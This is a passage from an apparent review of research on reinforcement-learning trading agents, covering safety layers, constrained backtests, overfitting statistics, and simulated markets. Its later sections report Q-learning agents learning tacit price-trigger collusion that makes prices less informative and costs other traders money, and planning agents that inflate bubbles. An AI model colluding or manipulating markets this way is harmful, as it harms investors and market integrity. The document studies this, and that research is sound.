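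Li and colleagues tested RiPO on ten of the largest companies in the S&P 500, with ten runs of each method. In 2019, when the market rose, RiPO returned 20.2 per cent and TD3 alone returned 15.7 per cent. The standard deviations between runs were 14 and 19 percentage points, so this difference may be luck. The results were much clearer in a test from January 2021 to October 2022, after training on 2015 to 2019 and tuning on 2020:

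| Version | Annual return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 alone | −24.3% | 53.4% |
| Fixed limit, full correction | −23.3% | 48.9% |
| Fixed limit, partial correction | −18.8% | 44.4% |
| Moving limit, full correction | −6.7% | 25.6% |
| Moving limit, partial correction (RiPO) | −6.6% | 25.8% |

The other eight methods in the comparison had drawdowns of 49 to 68 per cent. But a fixed volatility limit barely improved on TD3, and nearly all the protection came from lowering the limit after poor returns. That rule works well in a long decline but would probably protect less in a sudden crash, because recent returns would still be good when the crash began.

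A theorem from control theory shows that a barrier keeps a system safe, but it assumes a correct model of the next state. RiPO has only estimates from past prices. Li and colleagues accept that managing portfolio risk is "not an absolute control" and aim to reduce large losses instead of ruling them out.

### A drawdown limit on four stock markets

*Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests a drawdown barrier in a system called BRaG. Inverse reinforcement learning works out what to reward from examples of expert behaviour. BRaG's experts are four simple trading rules, such as buying recent winners, and one PPO agent. The system blends their trades into one set of examples, called a barycentre, which gives more weight to experts with higher Sharpe ratios. The agent learns to imitate these examples, then trains with PPO on actual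 returns.

The researchers used thirty shares from each of four markets. They trained the agent to imitate the experts on prices from 2010 to 2020, trained it with PPO on prices from 2021 to 2023, and tested it on prices from January 2024 to September 2025 with a trading cost of 0.1 per cent. The table compares the results of BRaG and ordinary PPO, averaged over five runs.

| Market | Return, BRaG | Return, PPO | Maximum drawdown, BRaG | Maximum drawdown, PPO |
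|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.0% | 35.6% | 18.0% | 16.2% |
| United Kingdom | 64.2% | 32.3% | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| India | 34.1% | 21.4% | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| Taiwan | 106.8% | 66.5% | 28.4% | 26.5% |

BRaG had a higher return and Sharpe ratio than all sixteen alternatives in every market, but in two markets its drawdown was larger than PPO's. Removing only the barrier is a better test of its effect. On the American shares, this raised the maximum drawdown from 18.0 to 25.9 per cent and lowered the Sharpe ratio from 1.47 to 1.26, while the return hardly changed. Removing the imitation stage cut the return to 33.5 per cent. The barrier therefore appears to have reduced drawdowns with little loss of profit, although this comparison covered only one market.

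The backtests do not show that the barrier enforces its limit. The researchers tried limits between 5 and 20 per cent on the American shares but do not say which they used for the main results. If they used any of these limits in Taiwan, the average drawdown of 28.4 per cent exceeded it.

A likely weakness is the assumed bad move, the average return over the last 20 days minus one standard deviation. If returns were normal, about one day in six would be worse than this. BRaG partly compensates by setting $\alpha$ to 0.1, but the protection weakens in calm markets. Suppose a share's gains have averaged 0.2 per cent a day with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent. The assumed loss is then 0.3 per cent. With a cushion of 4, the layer would allow a position of 0.4 / 0.003 = 133, more than the whole account of 94. If the agent invested everything, a gap of 15 per cent would reduce the account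 to 79.9.

### A guarantee that allows for forecast errors

Zhang proves a guarantee for Tail-Safe, a system that hedges options on the S&P 500 and the VIX. The agent trains with a version of PPO designed to reduce CVaR. Its safety layer is a quadratic program that can include barriers for leverage, short sales and drawdown. The program also caps the size of trades, keeps the portfolio within a band around its ideal hedge, and requires each trade to agree with several signals about which direction is profitable.

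The proof assumes that the layer's forecast error never exceeds a known bound, and the layer must hold back enough margin to absorb an error of that size. In the drawdown example, if the forecast of the account could be wrong by up to 1, the layer would have to treat the cushion of 4 as 3, and the largest position would fall from 50 to 37.5. With this margin, an agent that starts in a safe state stays safe, provided that in every period at least one available order meets all the limits.

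Zhang also proves that the layer makes the smallest possible change to the agent's order after an adjustment for trading costs. Because of this adjustment, the layer may change an order that already meets every limit.

Zhang tested Tail-Safe in simulated markets with bid-ask spreads and market impact, including scenarios with unusual volatility, high trading costs or options close to expiry. In the worst 1 to 3 per cent of cases, Tail-Safe did better than a baseline that used only the quadratic program, and elsewhere the two had similar results. Tail-Safe never broke the hard limits when the program had a solution that met them all, but this follows almost directly from how the layer works.

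A more informative test kept the layer but trained the agent without CVaR. The agent still respected the hard limits, but its worst losses were larger than Tail-Safe's. An agent can still make bad trades within a safety layer's limits, so the layer does not replace training that accounts for risk. Removing the direction rule and the tighter limits near expiry also led to larger drawdowns. These experiments cannot show whether the bound on forecast errors would hold in a real market, where a sudden jump could exceed any bound estimated from calm data.

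### When no allowed order exists

Limits can conflict with each other or with the state of the account. After the 15 per cent gap, the account in the example stands at 86.5 and $h$ is −3.5 per cent. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, BRaG's barrier condition then requires $h$ to rise to at least −3.15 per cent, which means an account of at least 86.85. Selling everything would leave the account at 86.5, so if the pessimistic forecast shows every share falling, no order satisfies the condition. BRaG's design does not specify what the layer should do in this case.

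RiPO faces a similar problem because its portfolio is always fully invested in the ten shares. If all of them become volatile at once, it has no cash to move into. RiPO then relaxes the volatility limit step by step until it finds a solution or reaches a stopping rule. Tail-Safe adds a slack variable to each barrier condition, which lets the solver break the condition in exchange for a large penalty. Both methods produce an order when the limits conflict, but they give up the guarantee to do so. A designer can reduce the damage by deciding in advance which limits the system may relax, and by always allowing orders that reduce risk.

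The agent may also be unable to carry out a safe order. Suppose the position of 50 loses 4 per cent of its value. It is now worth 48, the account is at 92, and the cushion of 2 allows a position of only 25. The agent should sell 23, but if buyers take only 10, it still holds 38. A further fall of 8 per cent reduces the account by 3.04 to 88.96, which is below the floor, although neither fall exceeded the assumed worst move. Selling a large position can also push the price down, especially if many agents have to sell at once.

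The backtests of RiPO and BRaG do not capture this problem, because they assume the agent can always complete its trades. Zhang recommends monitoring limits that are hard to model, such as those that depend on market liquidity, rather than claiming to guarantee them. A designer could also calculate the assumed worst loss over the time needed to sell the whole position, instead of over a single step.

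### Training with the layer and recording what it does

Adding a safety layer after training can put the agent in situations it has not learned to handle. Suppose an agent has learned to buy 100 units and later sell them in two orders of 50. If a new cap limits the purchase to 50, the first sale closes the position and the second creates a short position. A layer that checks each order separately can also add risk. If the agent tries to buy one stock and short a similar one, and the layer blocks only the short sale, the agent is left with an unhedged bet.

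All three systems therefore keep the layer in place during training, but the agent may come to depend on it. With a cap of 50, proposals of 60, 100 and 1,000 all become positions of 50 and earn the same reward, so training does not discourage the larger proposals. If someone later raises the cap to 500, or a fault disables it, the agent may take a far larger position than any it held in training.

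Penalising the agent whenever the layer corrects it can reduce this dependence. BRaG penalises breaking the barrier condition. Tail-Safe's penalty applies only when the solver needs slack or fails, so it does not discourage excessive orders that the layer can easily correct. RiPO has no such penalty, but it records the final portfolio instead of the agent's proposal, so TD3 at least learns from the trades that produced the reward.

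To check whether a trained agent depends on the safety layer, a firm can run it in a simulator with the layer switched off and count how often its orders break the limits. BRaG reports a test without the barrier but does not say whether the agent was retrained first, so the test does not show whether the agent depended on the barrier.

Once the agent is trading, staff can spot problems early by logging the layer's interventions. Zhang's design records which rules affected each order, how far the layer changed it, how much slack the solver used and how long it took. If the layer changes an order but meets every limit, staff only monitor the log. Any use of slack leads to a partial freeze on trading and a review within a day. If the solver fails, the system switches to the baseline and staff have four hours to find the cause. That baseline also uses a quadratic program, so a firm would need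 a simpler backup too, such as the firm-level limits that apply to all its orders.

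## Backtests: agents with and without risk constraints on past prices

Most experiments on constrained trading agents, including the tests of RiPO and BRaG, use past prices. To find out what a constraint does, researchers have to train the same agent with and without it, changing nothing else. Few have done so, and their results conflict.

### A risk penalty on natural-gas futures

For the University of Oslo master's thesis *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets*, Hanetho (2024) trained agents to trade European natural-gas futures, with penalties of different sizes for variable returns. The agents learned from prices from 2011 to 2013. Hanetho used prices from 2014 to 2016 to decide when to stop training, then tested the agents on prices from 2017 to 2022, a period that includes the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022. The agents could bet on rising or falling prices and paid 0.02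 per cent per trade. The table shows average results across four types of agent, with ten runs of each.

| Penalty | Annual return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 59.1% | 0.53 | 71.0% |
| 0.01 | 31.4% | 38.3% | 0.82 | 56.2% |
| 0.1 | 20.2% | 26.2% | 0.72 | 40.4% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 24.3% | 0.68 | 39.4% |
| Buying and holding | 27.1% | 72.1% | 0.38 | 87.7% |

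The smallest penalty reduced the drawdown by 15 percentage points without reducing the return. The largest reduced it by 32 points, but the return fell by nearly half.

An investor can also reduce risk by keeping part of the account in cash, which leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged. With 65 per cent of the account in the unpenalised agents and the rest in cash earning no interest, the standard deviation would have matched that of the agents with the smallest penalty, but the return would have been 20 per cent a year instead of 31. So the penalty did more than shrink positions. Penalised agents had a higher Sharpe ratio than the same type of agent without a penalty in eleven of twelve cases, and a smaller drawdown in all twelve.

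However, all twelve cases come from one market and one test period. Hanetho also used the test results to identify 0.01 as the best penalty, so a trader in 2016 would not have known to choose it.

### Rules about what a portfolio may hold

Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, gave PPO agents rules like those that institutional investors agree with their clients. The agents divided their money among ten exchange-traded funds that held shares, bonds, gold or silver. A statistical model labelled each day as a bull market, a bear market or a crisis, and the rules depended on the label. For example, shares could make up at most 80 per cent of the portfolio in a bull market and 30 per cent in a crisis.

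During training, the algorithm samples eight portfolios from the agent's current policy and scores how well they satisfy the rules. It then adds to the training loss a term that grows as the average score falls. This term is not part of the reward but, as with a reward penalty, a large enough profit could in principle outweigh it.

The researchers trained the agents on prices from 2005 to 2020 and tested them from January 2021 to May 2026, without trading costs. The figures after ± are standard deviations across five seeds.

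| Version | Days breaking the rules | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Daily CVaR (worst 5%) | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 97.9% | 92.2 ± 56.3% | 0.69 ± 0.25 | 2.73% | 29.4% |
| Penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 58.7 ± 8.7% | 0.74 ± 0.06 | 1.82% | 22.9% |
| Rules in the training loss | 4.8% | 39.8 ± 5.7% | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 1.67% | 25.4% |
| Fixed rule, no learning | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 | 1.69% | 21.1% |

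The unconstrained agents received the same market labels but raised their holdings of shares from 55 per cent in bull markets to 68 per cent in crises. Putting the rules in the training loss corrected this and reduced CVaR by more than a third. But an investor could have achieved the same CVaR by putting 61 per cent of the account in the unconstrained agent and the rest in cash. This would have kept the higher Sharpe ratio, with a drawdown below 20 per cent. It would also have broken the rules, and an institution may care more about following them than about the Sharpe ratio.

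The rules made results much more consistent between seeds, but they also largely determined the portfolio. In bull markets, the constrained agents held almost exactly the middle of the permitted ranges. The fixed rule in the last row, which starts with equal amounts in every fund and adjusts them to comply, had a higher average Sharpe ratio than any trained agent.

### Two comparisons that found no benefit

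*Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (Nawathe, Panguluri and colleagues, 2024) compares networks trained on profit with the same networks trained on the differential Sharpe ratio. The training data covered shares in the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, from 2010 to 2017, and the test data covered 2018 to 2019. Three types of network and three sets of input data gave nine comparisons.

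The agents trained on profit had the higher Sharpe ratio in seven of the nine. On average, they returned 12.3 per cent over the two years with a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, against 10.7 per cent and 0.38 for the agents trained on the differential Sharpe ratio. Average drawdowns were almost the same, at 19.5 and 19.9 per cent, so the experiment offers no evidence that rewarding risk-adjusted returns reduced risk. Nawathe and colleagues think the differential Sharpe ratio is harder to learn. The gap in Sharpe ratios is too small to prove that profit is the better reward, because a Sharpe ratio measured over two years has a standard error of about 0.7.

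Benhenda (2025), in *FinRL-DeepSeek*, added a constraint on CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases, to PPO agents that traded Nasdaq-100 shares. The training data apparently ran from 2013 to 2018 and the test data from 2019 to 2023. The constraint worsened the measured CVaR from 3.9 to 4.4 per cent. The information ratio, which is the average return above a benchmark divided by the variability of that difference, fell from 0.010 to −0.015. Benhenda did not report Sharpe ratios or maximum drawdowns.

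This difference may be luck, since the study describes only two runs. In another test, a language model's advice changed the size of the PPO agent's orders by at most 1 per cent, and CVaR rose from 3.9 to 4.6 per cent. Such small changes should hardly affect risk, so the rise more likely came from variation between training runs.

The constraint has two weaknesses. It limits low returns over a whole training episode, whereas the reported CVaR appears to describe single days. The formula in the paper also divides by 1 − α, which is 0.95 for the paper's example of α = 0.05, but an average over the worst 5 per cent requires dividing by 0.05. If the code follows the formula, the constraint covers nearly all outcomes instead of the worst ones.

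### Forcing an agent to hedge

Pairs traders look for two shares whose prices usually move together. When the gap between the prices becomes unusually wide, they buy the cheaper share and short the other. They profit if the gap closes, whichever way the market moves.

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Enhancing Financial Algorithms for Pairs Trading using Reinforcement Learning*, Petre-Luca (2026) compared PPO agents that had to keep this hedge with freer agents that chose each position separately. Both had a logarithmic reward and could not borrow, so even the freer agents had some protection against ruin. They trained on simulated prices modelled on 2016 to 2019 and traded on real prices from 2020 to 2023, with four seeds. The benchmark was a simple rule that opened a hedged position when the gap was two standard deviations from its average, closed it when the gap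 had narrowed, and otherwise held cash earning 5 per cent a year.

| Pair and strategy | Annual return, no costs | Sharpe ratio, no costs | Annual return, costs of 0.1% | Sharpe ratio, costs of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard, hedged agent | 7% | 0.32 | 3% | −0.36 |
| Visa and Mastercard, freer agent | 11% | 0.23 | 10% | 0.36 |
| Visa and Mastercard, simple rule | 8% | 0.65 | 5% | 0.11 |
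| McDonald's and Yum, hedged agent | 4% | −0.15 | 2% | −0.39 |
| McDonald's and Yum, freer agent | 9% | 0.27 | 6% | 0.19 |
| McDonald's and Yum, simple rule | 8% | 0.43 | 7% | 0.24 |

For the hedged agents without costs, the text of the thesis gives Sharpe ratios of 0.22 and 0.11, which differ from those in the table. Where the text gives 0.11, the table's negative figure must be right, because the agent earned less than cash.

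Without trading costs, the hedge reduced the standard deviation of returns across seeds from 5 percentage points to 1. But the hedged agents kept about 80 per cent of their capital in the pair, even when they could make little profit from the gap, and constantly adjusted their positions. On Visa and Mastercard, they traded 21 per cent of the account a day, which would cost about 5 per cent a year at the higher trading cost. Agents trained with this cost traded less, but still lost more than 2 per cent a year to it. The freer agents often bought both shares and profited from a rising market.

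Two pairs and four seeds are modest evidence, and Petre-Luca did not measure drawdown or CVaR. The main comparison also used only pairs that kept moving together during the test period, and nobody could have identified those pairs in 2019. This choice should have favoured the hedged agents, yet they still did worse than the simple rule.

### Systems that change several things at once

*FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026) adds three safeguards to a trading agent that uses a language model's reading of the news. A filter discards unreliable warnings from the model, a penalty discourages dangerous positions, and an emergency rule sells the agent's holdings. With these safeguards, the maximum drawdown on American technology shares fell from 58.37 to 56.09 per cent, and returns rose.

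Even if this improvement is real, it is tiny. An account that peaked at 100 would have fallen to 44 instead of 42. An emergency rule that sold everything early in the decline and stayed out would have prevented most of this loss. Because the system combined all three safeguards, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

Chen, Li and Wang (2026), in *MARS*, reported much larger improvements with a more complicated system that combines ten agents with different risk tolerances. For each agent, a separate network predicts a risk score from the portfolio's concentration, leverage and volatility, and training penalises the agent when the score exceeds its tolerance. The reward also penalises recent volatility and drawdown. A controller blends the agents' proposed trades, and rules then cap each position at 20 per cent of the portfolio, keep some cash and ban short sales.

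The MARS paper reports backtests on American and Hong Kong shares in a bad year, 2022, and a good one, 2024. For each test, MARS was trained on five years of prices and tuned on the year before the test. All results come from a single random seed, and the paper does not report CVaR.

| Test | Return, MARS | Return, index | Sharpe ratio, MARS | Sharpe ratio, index | Maximum drawdown, MARS | Maximum drawdown, index |
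|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 2022 | −0.9% | −3.1% | −0.05 | −0.17 | 16.8% | 19.7% |
| Dow Jones, 2024 | 29.5% | 15.4% | 2.84 | 1.41 | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Hang Seng, 2022 | −14.5% | −19.8% | −0.66 | −0.64 | 32.7% | 41.1% |
| Hang Seng, 2024 | 16.2% | 24.5% | 1.49 | 1.10 | 7.4% | 17.1% |

MARS had a smaller drawdown than the index in all four tests, and a smaller drawdown than three rival learning systems in three of them. But Chen and colleagues never tested it without the risk penalties or the final rules, so the results don't show whether these caused the improvement. The only changes they tested were removing the controller, removing the differences between agents and changing the number of agents, all on the Dow in 2024. The return was 12 per cent with five agents, 29.5 per cent with ten and 20 per cent with fifteen, an uneven pattern that could easily be luck.

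The proposed explanation is also doubtful. The controller is supposed to rely on cautious agents when markets fall, but its average weights on cautious, neutral and aggressive agents were similar in both years. The paper describes the American portfolio as fifty shares from the Dow, an index with only thirty members, so it is unclear what the agents traded.

Penalised agents can also do worse than a buy-and-hold investor. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* trained drawdown-penalised PPO agents on data from 2013 to 2018 and tested them on thirty Nasdaq shares from 2019 to 2023. Over 21 seeds, the agents returned 195 per cent on average, while buying and holding the shares returned 244 per cent. One agent examined in detail had a maximum drawdown of 42.5 per cent, against 36.7 per cent for holding the shares, and a daily CVaR of 4.2 per cent, against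 4.0 per cent. It lost 39 per cent in 2022, when the shares lost 29 per cent. The same agent might have done even worse without the penalty, but the study did not train one that way.

### Prices that never react and crises that rarely come

A backtest normally fills every order at or near the recorded price, however large the order. Suppose an agent buys a stock that then rises by 0.3 per cent, and trading costs 0.1 per cent. The backtest records a profit of 0.2 per cent whether the agent buys a hundred shares or a million. If buying a million shares raises the average purchase price by 0.15 per cent and selling them lowers the average sale price by the same amount, the agent loses 0.1 per cent. Its orders might also change how other traders behave for the rest of the day.

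Petre-Luca defends this simplification for small portfolios of widely traded shares. Hanetho warns that it matters more for agents that trade more often. The simplification probably favours unconstrained agents in many comparisons, because they tend to take larger positions and trade more. Yıldız and colleagues make a similar argument about leaving out trading costs. But the simplification can also favour a constraint, such as a drawdown limit that forces an agent to sell during a crash, when buyers are scarce.

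Backtests also contain few crises. In a year of daily returns, the worst 5 per cent is about thirteen days, and the maximum drawdown often comes from a single episode. Nawathe and colleagues' test period had one large market decline, in late 2018. The five-year test by Yıldız and colleagues had only 97 crisis days. Compliance was least certain on those days, when it mattered most. The agents with rules in their training loss broke the rules 25 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between seeds.

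### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Suppose a researcher tests 100 strategies on five years of prices, and none of them has any skill. Their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, but some will look good by luck. Over $T$ years, measured annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.45 for five years. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best strategy's expected Sharpe ratio is

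$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 1.12$$

A five-year backtest that returns 17 per cent a year above the safe rate, with a volatility of 15 per cent, has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1. A single worthless strategy chosen in advance would do this well by luck only about once in 160 attempts. Among 100 worthless strategies, at least one does this well 46 per cent of the time. The best of them still has an expected Sharpe ratio of zero over the next five years.

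The table gives the expected Sharpe ratio of the best worthless strategy for other numbers of strategies and test lengths.

| Length of test | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| 2 years | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| 5 years | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.45 |
| 10 years | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.02 |

A researcher who tests ten penalty sizes with ten seeds each has tried 100 versions of an agent, and can easily do so without intending to search for a lucky one. These versions usually make similar trades, so the best of the 100 may benefit from luck no more than the best of ten independent strategies would.

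Testing several constrained versions of an agent and reporting only the best can exaggerate the benefit of a constraint. If researchers try ten constrained versions and only one unconstrained agent, the best constrained version could have a Sharpe ratio up to 0.69 higher over five years through luck alone. In a fair comparison, researchers would tune both agents equally and report every version.

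In the MARS results for the Dow in 2024, the full system had a Sharpe ratio of 2.84, about 1.0 above the average of the five versions tested. If five independent agents were equally good, luck alone would put the best about 1.2 above their average after one year. The versions of MARS traded the same shares, so luck should separate them by less, but one year is still too short to rule out luck as the explanation.

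### Detecting an overfitted agent

Researchers can correct for the number of strategies they tried by requiring a higher Sharpe ratio. Over five years, a single strategy chosen in advance needs a Sharpe ratio of about 0.74 to exceed what 95 per cent of worthless strategies would achieve. The best of 100 independent strategies needs about 1.47 to meet the same standard. The deflated Sharpe ratio makes a similar correction and also accounts for rare, large losses. Both methods require researchers to count every trial, including unpublished failures.

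Another test checks whether the version that wins in one part of the data also does well in the rest. A researcher can divide the history into six blocks and choose three of them in 20 different ways. For each choice, the researcher finds the best version on those three blocks and ranks it against the others on the remaining three. The share of splits in which the winner falls below the median estimates the probability of backtest overfitting. It should be about 50 per cent if every version is worthless and close to zero if one is clearly better.

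This test takes a lot of computing time with learning agents. An agent's results on the prices it trained on don't show how it will perform on new ones, so the researcher has to retrain every version for every split. With 50 versions and 20 splits, this takes 1,000 training runs, or about a week at the ten minutes per run that Petre-Luca needed on a laptop. The researcher should also leave out days near the boundaries between blocks, because many indicators use several weeks of prices and would carry information from one block into the next.

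An overfitted agent can still pass if all its versions exploit a trend that runs through the entire history. Comparing it with similar investments can expose this. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces* includes a strategy without reinforcement learning that used a language model's scores of news articles to choose ten of thirty shares. It returned 307 per cent, against 244 per cent for holding all thirty. But when the researchers divided the shares into three groups by amount of news coverage, the strategy did worse within each group than holding that group's shares. Its overall advantage came largely from favouring groups that happened to do well, and it disappeared when trading costs doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

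### How much of the benefit survives

The most credible benefit of risk constraints is smaller everyday losses, because holding smaller or more varied positions reduces them almost automatically. The natural-gas penalties and the allocation rules both made returns much less variable, and a lucky choice of version is unlikely to explain this.

There is much less evidence that constraints give a better return for the same risk. The natural-gas agents achieved this, as did RiPO in a falling market and BRaG on American shares. The stricter allocation rules, the differential Sharpe ratio, the CVaR constraint and the hedge with trading costs all had worse risk-adjusted results than the less constrained alternatives, although some of the differences were small.

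The reduction in returns also varied, from nothing to 14 percentage points a year for the natural-gas penalties and from 4 to 7 points for the hedge. Putting the allocation rules in the training loss reduced the average annualised return from about 13 per cent to 6.5. These agents traded in markets that rose over the test period, which favoured taking more risk. In a long decline, the constrained agents could have had higher returns than the unconstrained ones.

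These experiments probably understate how much constraints protect an account from ruin. The agents in the natural-gas, allocation and pairs-trading tests could not use leverage, even without the constraint under study, so the most dangerous bets were already impossible. In *Beyond Expectation*, where agents could build up leverage, only the risk-averse ones avoided catastrophic losses. A simple cap on leverage may therefore provide much of the protection while reducing returns less than more elaborate constraints do.

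## Simulated markets: collusion and price manipulation by learning agents

An agent can't learn to manipulate prices in a backtest, so researchers study manipulation in artificial markets, where every order affects the price and several agents learn at once. Goldstein argues that testing one algorithm at a time is not enough, because each algorithm's environment includes the others and changes as they learn. Researchers can't yet study these interactions in real trading data because they don't know which traders use which algorithms.

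### Two speculators in a simulated market

Dou and colleagues built a market in which a new asset trades in every period, much like an option on its last day. The asset's value varies around an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Two Q-learning agents act as speculators, and only they know the exact value before they trade. Noise traders trade at random, while long-term investors buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above 1, regardless of the asset's value in that period. The market maker sets the price from the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders. It tries to keep the price close to the asset's value without building up a large position, and it estimates the link between orders and value from the last 10,000 periods.

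In the main experiments, the long-term investors absorb almost all the orders, and each unit bought raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 2 today and the noise traders happen to stay out. The study's formulas then give these results:

| | Order, agent A | Order, agent B | Price | Profit, A | Profit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 | 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
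| Cartel | 125 | 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| A breaks ranks | 167 | 125 | 1.58 | 69.4 | 52.1 |

Under competition, neither agent can earn more by changing only its own order. In a cartel, the two agents choose the orders that maximise their joint profit. They buy less, which keeps the price low, and each earns 12.5 per cent more than under competition. But either agent could earn still more by returning to the larger order while the other keeps to the smaller one, so a cartel should be hard to sustain.

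Dou and colleagues scored the agents on a scale from 0, the competitive profit, to 1, the cartel's profit. They ran 1,000 simulations of each market. When there was little noise trading, the agents scored about 0.75 on average and each earned about 54 per period. This was only about 10 per cent more than competing agents would have earned, because even a perfect cartel of two gains just 12.5 per cent. As noise trading increased, the score fell at first and then rose again, reaching about 0.7 in the study's main high-noise market. The agents collude for different reasons when noise trading is low and when it is high.

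### Low noise: competing after a large price move

Each agent sees the previous period's price and value, so it can respond when the price moved further than it would have if both agents had restrained their trading.

The researchers waited until the agents had settled on their policies, then forced one of them to trade more aggressively for a single period. That agent earned more than usual and the other earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The response weakened a period later, and the agents went back to trading cautiously. In another test, the researchers added unexpected noise orders. Noise orders worth 0.25 per cent of an agent's usual order had no effect on average, while those worth 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all set off about the same amount of aggressive trading.

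Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Edward Green and Robert Porter described it in 1984 as a way for firms to collude without observing each other's actions. The firms avoid competing until the price crosses a threshold, then compete for a while. The prospect of that competition deters them from cheating.

In the example, an agent that cheats gains 6.9 once, then loses 6.9 in each period of competition that follows. With a discount factor of 0.95, the present value of the loss is 6.6 for one period, not quite enough to deter cheating, and 12.9 for two. The threat of competition works only if the agents can detect cheating, which raises the price by 0.08. They can detect this change in the low-noise market, where a typical random order moves the price by 0.0002, but not in the high-noise market, where a typical random order moves it by 0.2.

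The best evidence that the agents rely on past prices is that when Dou and colleagues hid the last price from them, the agents no longer learned to punish aggressive trading and their score fell to zero.

The agents learn such a strategy without any information about each other. At first both place random orders. Large orders earn more against a rival that trades at random, so both agents learn to place them. As exploration fades, both always place large orders, prices move a lot, and profits fall to the competitive level.

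Now and then, though, both agents happen to place small orders, and the price moves only moderately. Their estimates for large orders after a moderate price move gradually fall, because large orders lead back to the low profits of competition. Their estimates for small orders have hardly changed since the early stage of training, so they eventually become the highest. Both agents then switch to small orders, which keep price moves moderate. After a large price move, large orders still have the highest estimate, so both agents return to them. This return works as a punishment, although neither agent has any aim beyond its own profit.

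Patience and the number of rivals affect this kind of collusion much as they would among people. A higher discount factor, which makes agents more patient, raised the collusion score. With four or more speculators, each additional one lowered it.

### High noise: avoiding large orders after bad luck

In the high-noise market, an agent forced to trade aggressively also earned more at the other's expense, but the other agent did not respond. Dou and colleagues attribute the agents' caution in this market to a bias in how Q-learning handles lucky and unlucky outcomes, rather than to the threat of a response.

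Bad luck distorts a learning agent's estimates for longer than good luck does. Suppose a large order is worth 52 on average and a small one 50. If the agent tries the large order while noise traders are driving up the price by buying, its estimate for the large order falls to 45. It then switches to the small order and rarely collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the noise traders had been selling instead, the estimate might have risen to 60, but the agent would have kept placing large orders and the estimate would have fallen back to 52.

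This bias affects large orders more because their profits vary more. If noise traders buy 100 units, the price rises by 0.2, which costs an agent buying 167 units about 33 and an agent buying 125 units 25. Over time, both agents abandon large orders that would have been profitable, and each gains from the other's smaller orders. Noise can thus make Q-learning undervalue particular orders, even though it also tends to make Q-learning overestimate the value of a state.

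The agents scored 0.8 or 0.9 at the highest learning rates and only 0.1 or 0.2 at the lowest, because a high rate lets one bad result change an estimate more. The discount factor made little difference, as expected if no threat of future punishment is involved.

The high-noise result may partly reflect the orders that the agents could choose. The fifteen options ran from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one, or from about 121 to 171 units in the example. Two agents that learned nothing and always chose at random from this range would score about 0.68, close to the 0.7 in the main high-noise market, so that score is weak evidence of a bias towards caution. The scores of 0.8 and 0.9 at high learning rates are better evidence. Random choice can't explain the low-noise result, because the agents that couldn't see the last price had a similar range of orders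 and scored zero.

Prices can be noisy even when noise trading is low. When Dou and colleagues made the long-term investors much less important, the agents colluded through biased learning whether noise trading was low or high. In such a market, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from orders. Speculators have to trade cautiously to hide what they know, so random orders dominate the price and make it a poor guide to what the other speculator did.

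### The effect on prices and other traders

When speculators trade less aggressively, the price reflects less of what they know. In the example, where the asset is worth 2, the price is 1.67 under competition, 1.50 under a cartel, and about 1.58 when two agents score 0.75 by placing equal orders. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by how much the speculators' orders vary compared with the noise traders' orders. By this measure, prices are 44 per cent less informative under a cartel than under competition, and about 23 per cent less informative at a score of 0.75.

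In an earlier draft of the study, Dou and colleagues describe a paradox. Price-trigger collusion needs informative prices, because the agents use them to detect aggressive trading, but successful collusion makes prices less informative. If such agents dominate a market, its prices can't become perfectly informative.

Collusion also reduces liquidity, which the study measures by how little the market maker's position changes when noise traders place an order. In the low-noise market, the formulas imply that a full cartel would halve liquidity compared with competition. In either case, the market maker takes on less than a millionth of each additional order because long-term investors absorb the rest, so the effect on prices seems more important in this market than the effect on liquidity.

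The speculators' profits are other traders' losses. In the low-noise market, the long-term investors together lost about 108 per period, and the noise traders roughly broke even. In the high-noise market, the long-term investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Most of these losses would have occurred even without collusion, because the speculators know what the asset is worth. Two competing speculators would have earned about 98 together, so collusion cost the other traders about 10 per period.

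This kind of collusion does not make prices volatile. If anything, prices vary less when noise is low, because they respond less to changes in value. The agents have to learn a different strategy to produce the sharp rises and falls that worry financial supervisors.

### Agents that plan, and the bubbles they create

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second study by the same three economists. The agents in the first study learned only from the results of past trades, but the agents in this one also have a planning module that predicts how an order today will change the situations they face later.

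The market also differs in that it contains trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who bet that prices will return to value but can only bet a limited amount. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 104. The speculators buy together and push the price past 104. The rise attracts trend followers, whose buying takes the price to 110. The speculators then sell, and the price falls back to 104. The price has risen by 10 and fallen by 6 instead of rising once by 4, and a trend follower who bought at 109 and sold at 104 has lost 5. The same can happen in reverse after bad news.

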